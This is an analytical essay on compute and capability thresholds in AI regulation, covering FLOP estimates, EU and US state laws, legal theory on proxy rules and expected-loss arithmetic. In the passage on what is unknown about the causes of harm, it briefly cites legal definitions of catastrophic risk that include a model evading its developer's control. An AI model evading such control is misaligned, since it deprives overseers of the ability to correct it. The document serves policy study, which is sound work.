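# Compute and capability thresholds as regulatory proxies when the causes of AI harm are uncertain

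## What compute and capability thresholds are and where they are used

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set by law or voluntarily, above which a developer training an AI model takes on extra duties, such as assessing the model's dangers or reporting to a government. A capability threshold also triggers extra duties, but it is based on what tests or expert judgement show a model can do, such as give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Since 2023, the European Union, the US federal government and three American states have adopted compute thresholds, and leading AI companies have adopted their own capability thresholds.

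Lawmakers want to prevent serious harm, but they cannot measure it in advance, so they write rules around a proxy, something they can measure, such as compute. A rule built on a proxy can be overinclusive, covering harmless cases, or underinclusive, missing harmful ones, and it is usually both to some degree. The laws described below use compute mainly as a filter to select the models or developers that receive further scrutiny. Some treaty proposals would use it as a ceiling above which nobody may train a model.

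### Training compute and how to estimate it

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations a computer must perform to train a model. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. The two measures are easy to confuse. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, expands FLOPs as operations "per second", which would make the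 laws' thresholds apply to computing speed instead of total training compute.

For a language model there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of learning. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. (In models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

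Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26. The same model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold. On A100 chips at full speed, the training run would take about 190,000 chip-weeks, or ten weeks on 19,000 chips. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of full speed.

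The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for its own thresholds include an annex on this calculation. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a developer may either track its chip use or work from the model's architecture. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces some of the worked examples. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula. For a model that took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, it gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip.

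Regulators and researchers disagree over which stages of training should count toward a compute threshold. After the main training run, called pretraining, developers adjust a model further by fine-tuning it on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because the measured relation between compute and performance concerns that stage. They also note that later stages usually added only about 1 percent when they wrote (14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so the total would need constant updating. European and American laws count the later stages too. Heim and Koessler add that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so the exact method of counting hardly matters. That is reasonable for the overall trend, but the method can determine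 whether a model near a threshold crosses it. For example, a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP after pretraining crosses 10^26 if the later stages add 14 percent.

### From compute to capability to harm

The reasoning behind compute thresholds is that more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can then do more damage because many capabilities are dual-use. A model that helps chemists find medicines, for example, may also help someone find toxins. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set out this reasoning and observe that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, since harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. They call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk because it is itself only a proxy for capability.

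A regulator can set a threshold at any point on the chain, and that choice determines how early anyone can tell whether a model exceeds it.

Compute is the first measure available, because a developer can estimate it from the training plan before the run begins and calculate it before releasing the model. Heim and Koessler add that an outside party, such as the company renting out the chips, can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets.

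By 2024, three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published policies that tie extra safety measures to capabilities in areas such as weapons, cyberattack, persuasion and autonomy. Capability thresholds are more closely related to potential harm than compute thresholds are, but they can be applied only after the developer has spent the money to build a model that can be tested. They also depend on the quality of the tests.

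A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm itself. Koessler and colleagues give a hypothetical example for AI, in which a model must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries already use risk thresholds, such as the American aviation standard that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can estimate that probability from the failure records of parts and aircraft, but there is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI models. AI developers can estimate risk before release, but Koessler and colleagues judge such estimates "still highly unreliable".

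They therefore advise regulators to use compute as a first filter, capability as the main trigger for safety measures, and risk estimates as one consideration in setting the capability thresholds. They reject using compute to decide whether a risky activity may proceed, as a compute ceiling would.

### The legal lines

The EU's line is, in form, a capability test with a compute shortcut. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes those capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The presumption is rebuttable: providers may contest the classification, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports. It also does not mark the edge of the category,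 because the Commission may designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In a recital that Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces, the EU's legislators called compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", which is a modest claim. (A lower line, at 10^23 FLOP, helps to decide which models are general-purpose at all. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that specialised models above it, for weather forecasting or transcription for example, stay outside.)

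The American threshold goes back to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Order 14148 (Pistillo et al.). California's legislature put the same threshold into SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then into SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. New York and Illinois then adopted almost identical definitions.

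| Legal line | Training compute | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Above 10^25 FLOP: rebuttable presumption of high impact capabilities | None | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 operations | None | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties only | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
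| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year defines a "large frontier developer" | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties only | Takes effect 1 January 2027; some duties begin in 2028 |

The EU date comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, and the Commission's page, which carries the text as of 27 July 2026, still gives the figure as 10^25. The text of California's statute comes from an archive copy, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and its starting date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The official texts for New York and Illinois are New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New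 York legislators recently replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's law has two tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a basic transparency report, whatever their revenue, as Davis Wright Tremaine also points out. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. CSIS overlooks the first tier when it describes the law as covering only models whose developers earn at least $500 million. The law uses training compute as a proxy for danger and revenue as a proxy for the ability to bear the cost of compliance. In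 its findings, the legislature mentions a wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds affects how many models exceed each one. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP as of May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These are probably undercounts, since developers seldom publish how much compute they use. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold of 10^25 within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it but had received no commitment.

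Both systems allow for revision. The European Commission must amend the EU figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all of these criteria, but none of them concerns how closely compute tracks harm.

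### What is unknown about the causes of harm

The three state laws target "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The EU's list of risks is longer and includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

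These definitions specify the outcomes legislators want to avoid, but do not establish that models above 10^26 operations cause them or that models below cannot. California's legislature recorded a "concern" in its findings that advanced systems "could have" dangerous capabilities, and acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Newsom had put this more strongly when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones the bill covered.

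Nobody has established which capabilities, at what level, lead to serious harm. Companies have drawn up lists of such capabilities, but Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was. Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026, illustrates the difference. It could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. That is strong evidence of a capability, but the damage from an open release would have depended on who used the model and how fast defenders could repair the software.

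The route from capability to harm is also uncertain. Analysts try to trace it with risk models, which map the pathways from a risk factor, such as an AI model's knowledge of biology, to a harm such as deaths. Koessler and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to map every pathway for any technology, and harder still for a general-purpose one. They advise developers to begin with a handful of key scenarios. A threshold based on those scenarios would protect against others only by chance.

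The amount of harm to expect is also uncertain, as is how it changes with the size of a training run. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, acknowledge "high uncertainty" about the risk from models at different levels of compute, and conclude that a low threshold may be overinclusive and a high one underinclusive. No known figure in FLOP marks a point below which serious harm cannot occur or above which it becomes probable.

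A defender of thresholds can accept all of this, because the defence relies on a weaker claim, that a government makes safe outcomes more likely by setting a threshold and that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Can that claim justify a compute or capability threshold, as either a filter or a ceiling, without proof that harm requires what the threshold measures?

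## Why a proxy need not be a necessary condition for harm

A rule can reduce a harm that sometimes happens without the thing the rule regulates. Sober drivers crash, and most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, but neither fact is much of an argument against a limit on blood alcohol. The argument for AI thresholds has the same structure:

1. A government wants to prevent serious harm from AI models but cannot tell in advance which models will lead to it.
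2. It can tell in advance which models exceed a threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP of training compute.
3. Models above the threshold are more likely to lead to serious harm than models below it.
4. If the government scrutinises the models above the threshold, or forbids them, safe outcomes become more likely than they would be without the rule.
5. That gain is worth its cost, including the burden on developers of harmless models.
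6. A rule that makes safe outcomes more likely at an acceptable cost is warranted.
7. Therefore, the threshold is warranted.

The argument does not imply that a model must cross the threshold to cause harm. Governor Newsom's warning about smaller models is consistent with all the premises, but it is a reason to think that the gain in premise 4 is smaller than it looks.

The conclusion follows from premises 4, 5 and 6 alone. Premises 1 to 3 support premise 4, and they support it much better when the government scrutinises models than when it forbids them.

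### Necessary, sufficient or associated

People who argue about thresholds often conflate three claims. In the formulas below, P(harm | above) is the probability that a model above the threshold leads to serious harm.

- Crossing the line is necessary for harm. Then no model below it leads to serious harm, and P(harm | below) = 0.
- Crossing the line is sufficient for harm. Then every model above it leads to serious harm, and P(harm | above) = 1.
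- Crossing the line is associated with more harm, so that P(harm | above) > P(harm | below).

A threshold rule can be underinclusive unless crossing the threshold is necessary for harm, and overinclusive unless crossing is sufficient. If crossing is only associated with harm, the rule can be both. Suppose that one in 1,000 models above the threshold leads to serious harm, and one in 100,000 below it. Models above the threshold are then a hundred times as likely to be harmful, but 999 out of 1,000 models that the rule covers are harmless. If there are also a hundred times as many models below the threshold as above it, the rule misses half of all harmful models. Even so, a regulator who can examine only 1,000 models should choose ones above the threshold.

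The danger of some small models therefore does not show that size is useless to a regulator. A necessary condition for harm can also be a poor threshold. Every harmful AI model runs on electricity, but so does every harmless one, so a rule covering models that use electricity would cover all of them.

### Punishing people for evidence

Legal theorists have argued about proxies of this kind for more than two centuries. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described what he called presumed or evidentiary offences, in which the law punishes conduct because it probably indicates a wrong, even though the conduct is not wrong in itself. One of his examples was possessing shipwrecked property with its identifying marks painted over. An honest owner might do this to remove a previous owner's marks, but most people who did it were hiding a theft. Another law treated a woman as guilty of infanticide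 if she had not reported the birth of a child who later went missing, although she might have sent the child to live with distant relatives. According to *Bentham on Presumed Offences* (Schauer, 2011), Bentham accepted such offences grudgingly, as a remedy for poor judges and poor procedure.

Schauer and Zeckhauser argue in *Regulation by generalization* (2007) that Bentham was wrong to think these offences exceptional. Legislators forbid driving through a red light, although their concern is unsafe driving. They set speed limits that apply even to a careful driver on a clear, dry, empty road. They let people vote at 18 because most people are mature enough by then, and they do not let a 15-year-old drive even if she can prove she is more responsible than the typical 20-year-old. Each rule is overinclusive, underinclusive or both, but hardly anyone thinks that is a reason to abolish it.

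Schauer and Zeckhauser's closest parallel to an AI reporting duty concerns cash. Anyone who enters or leaves the United States with more than $10,000 in currency must report it to customs or face a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison. Carrying the money is legal in any amount, but Congress requires the report because people who travel with large sums are much more likely than other travellers to be laundering money or trading in drugs. Bajakajian deliberately failed to report $357,144, and the government tried to keep all of it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that this was an excessive fine, and refused to infer from his failure to report that he was guilty of anything more. Schauer and Zeckhauser think the Court was too reluctant to draw an obvious inference. But the ruling did not strike down the reporting duty, and it suggests a sensible limit on penalties, which should be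 proportionate to the failure to report rather than to any crime the report might have exposed.

American courts have sometimes gone further and struck down the rule itself. In 1956 New York's legislature made it a crime to knowingly sell a magazine without its cover. Wholesalers could return unsold magazines to the distributor for full credit, and to save on transport they sent back only the covers. They were expected to destroy the rest, but some of the coverless magazines ended up on sale in second-hand bookshops. Judge Fuld (1961), in *People v. Bunis*, held for a unanimous court that legislators may not criminalise innocent conduct "merely because it is sometimes done improperly". He conceded that a ban on all such sales would tend to prevent the corrupt ones, but thought it unjustified because it also covered so many sales that had nothing to do with fraud. His objection was therefore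 to premise 6. He left open whether a law aimed only at the corrupt trade would have been valid.

The Supreme Court briefly took a similar view. The University of Connecticut charged non-residents higher tuition, and it classed anyone who had lived in another state at any point in the year before enrolling as a non-resident for their whole degree. In *Vlandis v. Kline* (1973) the Court struck down this rule because it gave students who had since become residents no chance to prove it. The Court abandoned the doctrine two years later in *Weinberger v. Salfi*, recognising that nearly all legislation classifies people imprecisely. The EU's threshold would have met even the *Vlandis* requirement, because its presumption can be rebutted. The American state laws define a frontier developer by the number of training operations itself, so a developer that proves a particular model harmless still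 meets the definition.

*Salfi* did not settle the question for criminal law. New York has never overruled the magazine case, and Florida courts have since used similar reasoning to strike down bans on possessing hoax bombs and on selling spray paint to minors.

### Three objections

The philosopher of criminal law Douglas Husak, the moral philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, and the criminal law theorist Bernard Harcourt all object that a rule can do good on balance and still wrong the people it catches.

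Husak, as Schauer and Zeckhauser report him, thinks it profoundly unjust to convict someone for doing a thing that merely indicates wrongdoing, and that the state should have to prove the wrong itself. Schauer and Zeckhauser reply that every conviction rests on probabilities. If proof beyond reasonable doubt means 99 percent certainty, about one convicted burglar in a hundred may be innocent, and nobody concludes that burglary should be legal. They admit that punishing people for an act that only indicates wrongdoing adds another chance of error. Suppose that selling coverless magazines is banned, that 99 percent of people who sell them are committing fraud, and that a court is 99 percent sure that a defendant sold one. The chance that he is innocent of fraud is then 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or almost 2 percent. But they say this is more of a familiar kind of error, and legislators can weigh it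 against the number of guilty people who would otherwise escape. They also point out that a law-abiding bookseller who knows about the ban can avoid punishment by obeying it.

The point about notice is weaker than they suggest. Notice lets an innocent person avoid punishment, but only by giving up something harmless, and the rule causes that loss even if the police never arrest anyone. How much the loss matters depends on what the rule requires. A traveller with legitimate cash loses a few minutes filling in a form, while the bookseller loses a line of trade.

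Thomson's objection starts from a case in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), in which a taxi weaving across the road at night forces Mrs Smith to swerve into a parked car. She could not see the taxi's colour, but six out of ten taxis in town that night belonged to Red Cab. The probability that Red Cab was responsible is therefore 0.6, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more probable than not. Most people still feel uneasy about making Red Cab pay.

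She suspects that the evidence lacks a causal connection to the fact it is meant to prove. A witness to whom the taxi looked red would supply one, because the taxi's being red would explain what the witness saw. Proof that Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening, and that it turned into a drunken brawl, would also supply one, because the party would explain the accident. The company's share of the town's taxis does not explain who hit whom. The philosopher Ross lists several rival diagnoses, including the view that statistics alone never justify outright belief. Schauer and Zeckhauser answer that the contrast between direct and statistical evidence is exaggerated. Someone who sees open umbrellas infers that it is raining, but someone who relies on a friend's report of rain also makes inferences, including about the friend's eyesight.

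Thomson's own essay offers a better answer by comparing a verdict to saying "I know", which invites others to rely on what follows and so requires something close to a guarantee. A speaker who says only that something is highly probable takes on less responsibility. Thomson adds that the speaker must be surer the more the listener would lose by relying on a mistake, relative to ignoring a truth. A court that finds against Red Cab declares that the company caused an injury, whereas a government that asks for a safety report because a model took more than 10^26 operations to train declares only that the model is worth examining. If compute does contribute to dangerous capabilities, it would also help to explain the harm, which would make it more like the drunken party than the share of taxis.

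As Schauer and Zeckhauser describe him, Harcourt opposes all sanctions based on actuarial prediction, not just racial profiling, because he thinks people should answer for what they did and not for their group's statistics. Schauer and Zeckhauser respond that officials who judge each case individually also make mistakes, so abandoning general rules would not necessarily spare more innocent people. Harcourt's objection is strongest when people cannot leave the group, as with race, and is weaker against compute thresholds because developers choose how much compute to use.

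### Companies and reports

Schauer and Zeckhauser observe that people are more comfortable with probabilistic rules when the regulated party is an institution, is not accused of deceit, and is subject to the rule repeatedly, so that its good and bad luck can even out. For example, a government might charge a factory for pollution based on a reading from a downstream monitoring station, although smaller polluters or the weather could have affected the reading.

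AI developers fit this description fairly well, and a duty to report carries no accusation. Husak's objection is to criminal conviction, so it is much weaker here, though it regains some force if the state punishes a missing report as severely as the harm it feared. Thomson's objection is also weaker, because a report is not a finding of liability. The fact that developers are companies does less to answer her, since the defendant in her example was a taxi company.

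These points do not automatically apply to a ceiling. A ban on training a model deprives the developer and would-be users of the model and whatever good it would have done. Schauer and Zeckhauser accept that a proxy must be more reliable when its consequences are more severe. Their example is a hypothetical crime of possessing a smoking gun near someone who has just been killed. They say this crime would be much less objectionable if the gun indicated murder 99.9999 percent of the time and murder carried six months in prison instead of life.

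### Fixed numbers and case-by-case judgement

A government that doubts its proxy could instead require developers to take reasonable care. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats this as a choice about when to decide what the law requires. Legislators who write a rule decide before anyone acts, for instance by listing the substances that nobody may release into the water supply. If they write a standard instead, they forbid the release of "hazardous" substances and leave a court to decide afterwards which ones those are. A rule takes more work to write because someone must study the substances first, but it is easier to obey and enforce, and people comply with it better because they can find out what it requires.

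Rules work best when the conduct is frequent, because a rule is written once and saves effort each time it is applied, while standards work best when cases are rare and varied. By that test, a numerical threshold for frontier AI looks doubtful. By CSIS's count, so few models had crossed 10^26 FLOP by May 2026 that a regulator could have examined each one.

There are other reasons to fix a number in advance. Judgement after the fact deters carelessness only if the careless party can pay for the damage, and *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) notes that a bank which caused a massive harm could not. The same would presumably be true of an AI developer after a catastrophe. A regulator could avoid this problem by applying a standard before each release, but the paper identifies another. In its model, a regulator sees how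 much safety capital banks hold before deciding how much to require. A single large bank can exploit this by holding little, because it knows the regulator will prefer not to demand more if raising the amount later would be very expensive. A developer that has already paid for an enormous training run would have similar leverage over a regulator deciding whether to allow the model's release. This is a good reason to announce any ceiling before developers spend the money.

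Kotowski and colleagues also find that waiting has an advantage, because a regulator can learn from what firms do. This information is more useful the less certain the regulator is about the right policy. In their analysis, the large uncertainty about AI favors waiting, while the small number of leading developers favors setting a rule in advance. The EU compromises between the two approaches by fixing a threshold but allowing exceptions above and below it.

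Kaplow makes two further points that matter for compute. A legislature can revise a rule when it learns more, so a number fixed now need not be permanent. A specific rule can also be easier to evade, as tax authorities know, because people can see exactly where it stops applying.

### Evidence and intervention

Schauer and Zeckhauser conclude that a regulator worried about one thing may regulate another if doing so reduces the first at a lower cost of compliance. Most of their article, however, is about whether the second thing is good evidence of the first. Regulating something that is good evidence of harm does not guarantee less harm, as their example of broken factory windows shows. Owners who neglect their windows tend to neglect their machinery too, so broken windows indicate danger to workers but do not cause it.

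Suppose a town has 100 factories. Twenty have broken windows, and 16 of those are unsafe. Of the 80 with intact windows, eight are unsafe. Inspectors with time for 20 visits would find about five unsafe factories if they chose at random. If they instead visit the 20 with broken windows, they find 16, and making the owners repair the machinery reduces the number of unsafe factories from 24 to eight.

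Now suppose the town bans broken windows instead of sending inspectors. Every owner repairs the windows, but the 24 unsafe factories are still unsafe because the broken windows were not what made them dangerous. The town has also lost its best means of finding them.

A filter uses compute the way the inspectors used the windows. It needs only a correlation, P(harm | above) > P(harm | below), strong enough to make the extra scrutiny worthwhile, whether compute causes harm or only accompanies it. The scrutiny must still do some good, just as the inspectors had to get the machinery repaired.

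A ceiling needs an effect of intervention. If do(limit) stands for the act of imposing the limit, its defender must show that

P(safe | do(limit)) > P(safe | do(no limit)).

This compares the same world under two policies, whereas the filter's condition compares two groups of models under one policy. A record of existing models might show that the larger ones are more dangerous, but it would not show what developers would do if a government banned them from building larger ones.

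There is reason to hope that targeting compute will work better than targeting broken windows, because more compute tends to make a model more capable. But restricting a cause may achieve little if people have substitutes for it. Schauer and Zeckhauser note that the $10,000 rule has a modest benefit if it merely leads drug couriers to hide their cash more carefully. An AI developer under a compute ceiling might likewise use better training methods to get the same capability from less compute. If those methods cut the compute required to a tenth, a developer limited to 10^25 FLOP could build a model that had previously taken 10^26. The ceiling would then only have delayed the dangerous model, and its value would depend on what people did with the extra time.

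Evasion can also undermine a threshold used as a filter, since developers may stop just below it to avoid the paperwork. But as long as compute contributes to capability, a developer who stays below the threshold must either accept a weaker model or find a better method, and few would do either to avoid writing a report. The temptation grows with the burden, so a threshold that works well as a filter may work less well if legislators turn it into a hard limit.

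Neither use requires the threshold to be a necessary condition for harm. A speed limit saves lives if it makes enough drivers slow down, even though people also die in crashes below it. But a ceiling would be much easier to defend if the threshold were a necessary condition. Every model needs electricity, so needing it doesn't distinguish the dangerous ones, but cutting it off would stop them all. If serious harm were proven to require a certain amount of compute, a well-enforced ceiling below that amount would prevent it just as surely. Without that proof, defending a ceiling requires evidence of how developers would respond, especially whether they could reach the same capabilities by other means and how long that would take.

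## Calculating whether a threshold makes safe outcomes more likely

Whether a threshold does more good than harm depends on how many dangerous models it covers, how many harmless ones it covers, and what the resulting legal duty achieves. As an invented example, suppose developers plan to release 50 models. Five are dangerous, meaning their capabilities could contribute to a catastrophe. A compute threshold covers four of those five and eight of the 45 harmless models. The developer of each covered model has a legal duty, such as carrying out a safety assessment, which costs one unit per model.

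| Quantity | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all models that are dangerous | 5 of 50, or 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of dangerous models that the threshold covers | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless models that the threshold covers | 8 of 45, or about 18% |
| Cost of coverage, c | What the duty costs developers, government and users, per model | 1 unit |
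| Loss from a dangerous model, D | Expected loss if the duty does not apply | Varies |
| Averted share, a | Fraction of D that the duty prevents | Varies |

The last two quantities matter only through their product, V = a × D, which is the loss averted by covering one dangerous model.

### The expected-loss rule

Covering a model always costs c but averts a loss only if the model is dangerous. If p is the share of dangerous models in some class, covering a model from that class averts p × V on average. A government should therefore cover the class when

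p × a × D > c, or equivalently p × V > c.

Four of the 12 models above the threshold are dangerous, so p is 1/3 and covering them is worthwhile when V exceeds 3. One of the 38 models below it is dangerous, so covering those as well is worthwhile only when V exceeds 38. The threshold averts 4V at a cost of 12, while covering all 50 models averts 5V at a cost of 50, so the totals also favor covering everything only when V exceeds 38.

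| V | No rule | Threshold | Cover all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −4 | −40 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | −25 |
| 10 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 108 | 100 |
| 50 | 0 | 188 | 200 |

Without the threshold, a regulator who could not tell the models apart would have to cover all of them or none, and would be indifferent between the two at V = 10. The threshold helps most at that value. When V is very small, the regulator should cover no models. When V is very large, it should cover all of them, because catching the one dangerous model below the threshold justifies covering the 37 harmless ones.

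Suppose that each dangerous model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, that a catastrophe costs $1 billion (the property-damage figure in the three state laws), and that covering a model costs $1 million. Then D is $20 million, or 20 units. If the duty averts half of that, V is 10.

A real estimate of D has to be built from several quantities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the expected number of attacks a year by the probability that an attack succeeds and by the harm from each success. It does this for each type of attack and subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. Because the factors multiply, a model that doubles both the number of attacks and their success rate quadruples the harm. But the inputs are weak. The paper uses an estimate of global cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent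 interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describes its parameter values as illustrative. It found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons.

The downside of coverage varies even more, because it depends on the duty imposed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring developers to register large models has little downside, but that restricting how they deploy models requires careful cost-benefit analysis. The rule supports that distinction, but a duty with little downside may also prevent very little harm, since registration helps only if somebody acts on it.

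Suppose that forbidding a model deprives users of 100 units of benefit, and that a ban averts all of D instead of half. The ban is then better than having no rule only when D exceeds 300, compared with 6 for the assessment duty, and better than the assessment duty only when D exceeds 594. This calculation favors the ban because it leaves out the possibility that someone builds an equally dangerous model some other way.

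### Odds and loss ratios

Doctors face a similar decision when they must treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, set out the usual rule, which is to treat when the expected benefit to a sick patient exceeds the expected harm to a healthy one. Written as odds, this is

p / (1 − p) > harm of treating a healthy patient / benefit of treating a sick one.

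Covering a harmless model wastes 1 unit, and covering a dangerous one gains V − 1 units after subtracting the 1 unit used to cover it. Coverage therefore produces a net gain on average when the odds that a covered model is dangerous exceed 1/(V − 1). Above the threshold, those odds are 4 to 8, or 1/2, so V must be greater than 3, as before.

Odds are useful because they separate what a regulator believed beforehand from what the threshold adds. Before the regulator considers compute, the odds that a model is dangerous are 5 to 45, or 1/9. A dangerous model is 4.5 times as likely as a harmless one to exceed the threshold (80 percent against about 18 percent). This factor is called the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the initial odds by it gives odds of 1/2 that a model above the threshold is dangerous. For models below the threshold, the likelihood ratio is 0.24, which reduces the odds from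 1/9 to 1/37.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to the decision to release a model after testing. Kaur defines a loss ratio L, the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Deployment is justified when the odds that the model is unsafe are no greater than 1/L. If those odds were O₀ before the test, a reassuring result must multiply them by no more than

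τ = 1 / (L × O₀).

A regulator who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, therefore needs evidence that divides those odds by 100. When harm is rare, getting such evidence from tests takes very large samples. In the invented example the starting odds are only 1/9, so the evidence needs to multiply them by 0.09 or less. Falling below the compute threshold multiplies them by 0.24, which is not enough to exempt a model from scrutiny at that loss ratio. This matches the earlier general result, because the loss ratio L equals V − 1, and smaller models should be exempt only while L is 37 or less.

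Kaur's formula compares deploying a model with delaying it, and assumes that a delay avoids the whole loss from an unsafe deployment. A duty to assess a model usually averts only part of the loss. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) includes that factor in a formula for medical treatment. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the product of the treatment's relative risk reduction and the loss from the disease. With D = 20 and a duty that averts half the loss, the corresponding probability is 1/(0.5 × 20), or 10 percent, so the regulator should cover models above the threshold but not those below it. If the duty averts only a tenth, the probability rises to 50 percent and the regulator should cover neither group.

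Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same uncertainty twice. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding the clot, which is also the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, so multiplying the chance of the disease by the chance of the outcome would count it twice. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If "dangerous" meant "will cause a catastrophe", multiplying by a further 2 percent would understate the risk fiftyfold, so the example defines dangerous models by what they can do.

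### The probability of a safe outcome

Expected loss is an average, but the argument for thresholds is about making safe outcomes more likely. Suppose again that each dangerous model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, and that harmless models have none. With no rule, the chance that no catastrophe happens is

0.98^5 = 90.4%.

If coverage halves the risk from the four dangerous models above the threshold, it becomes

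0.99^4 × 0.98 = 94.1%.

The fifth dangerous model is still below the threshold, so its risk is unchanged, and it now accounts for a third of the expected catastrophes. In this example, a model can cause harm without crossing the threshold, but adopting the threshold still makes a safe outcome more likely. Covering all 50 models would raise the probability of a safe outcome only to 95.1 percent and would require 38 more units.

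The improvement depends on the duty as much as on the threshold. If the duty averts nothing, the chance of a safe outcome stays at 90.4 percent, even if the threshold picks out all five dangerous models and no harmless ones. And if developers respond to the rule by moving two of the four covered models below the threshold without making them any less dangerous, the chance is

0.99^2 × 0.98^3 = 92.2%,

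which is about half the original improvement.

A threshold can therefore be justified, provided that:

1. **The threshold separates cases.** Dangerous models are more common above it than below it.
2. **The duty works.** Covering a dangerous model reduces the expected loss from it.
3. **Displacement is limited.** Developers do not escape the duty while keeping the danger.
4. **No feasible alternative does better.** The alternatives include no rule, a different threshold and a different kind of test.

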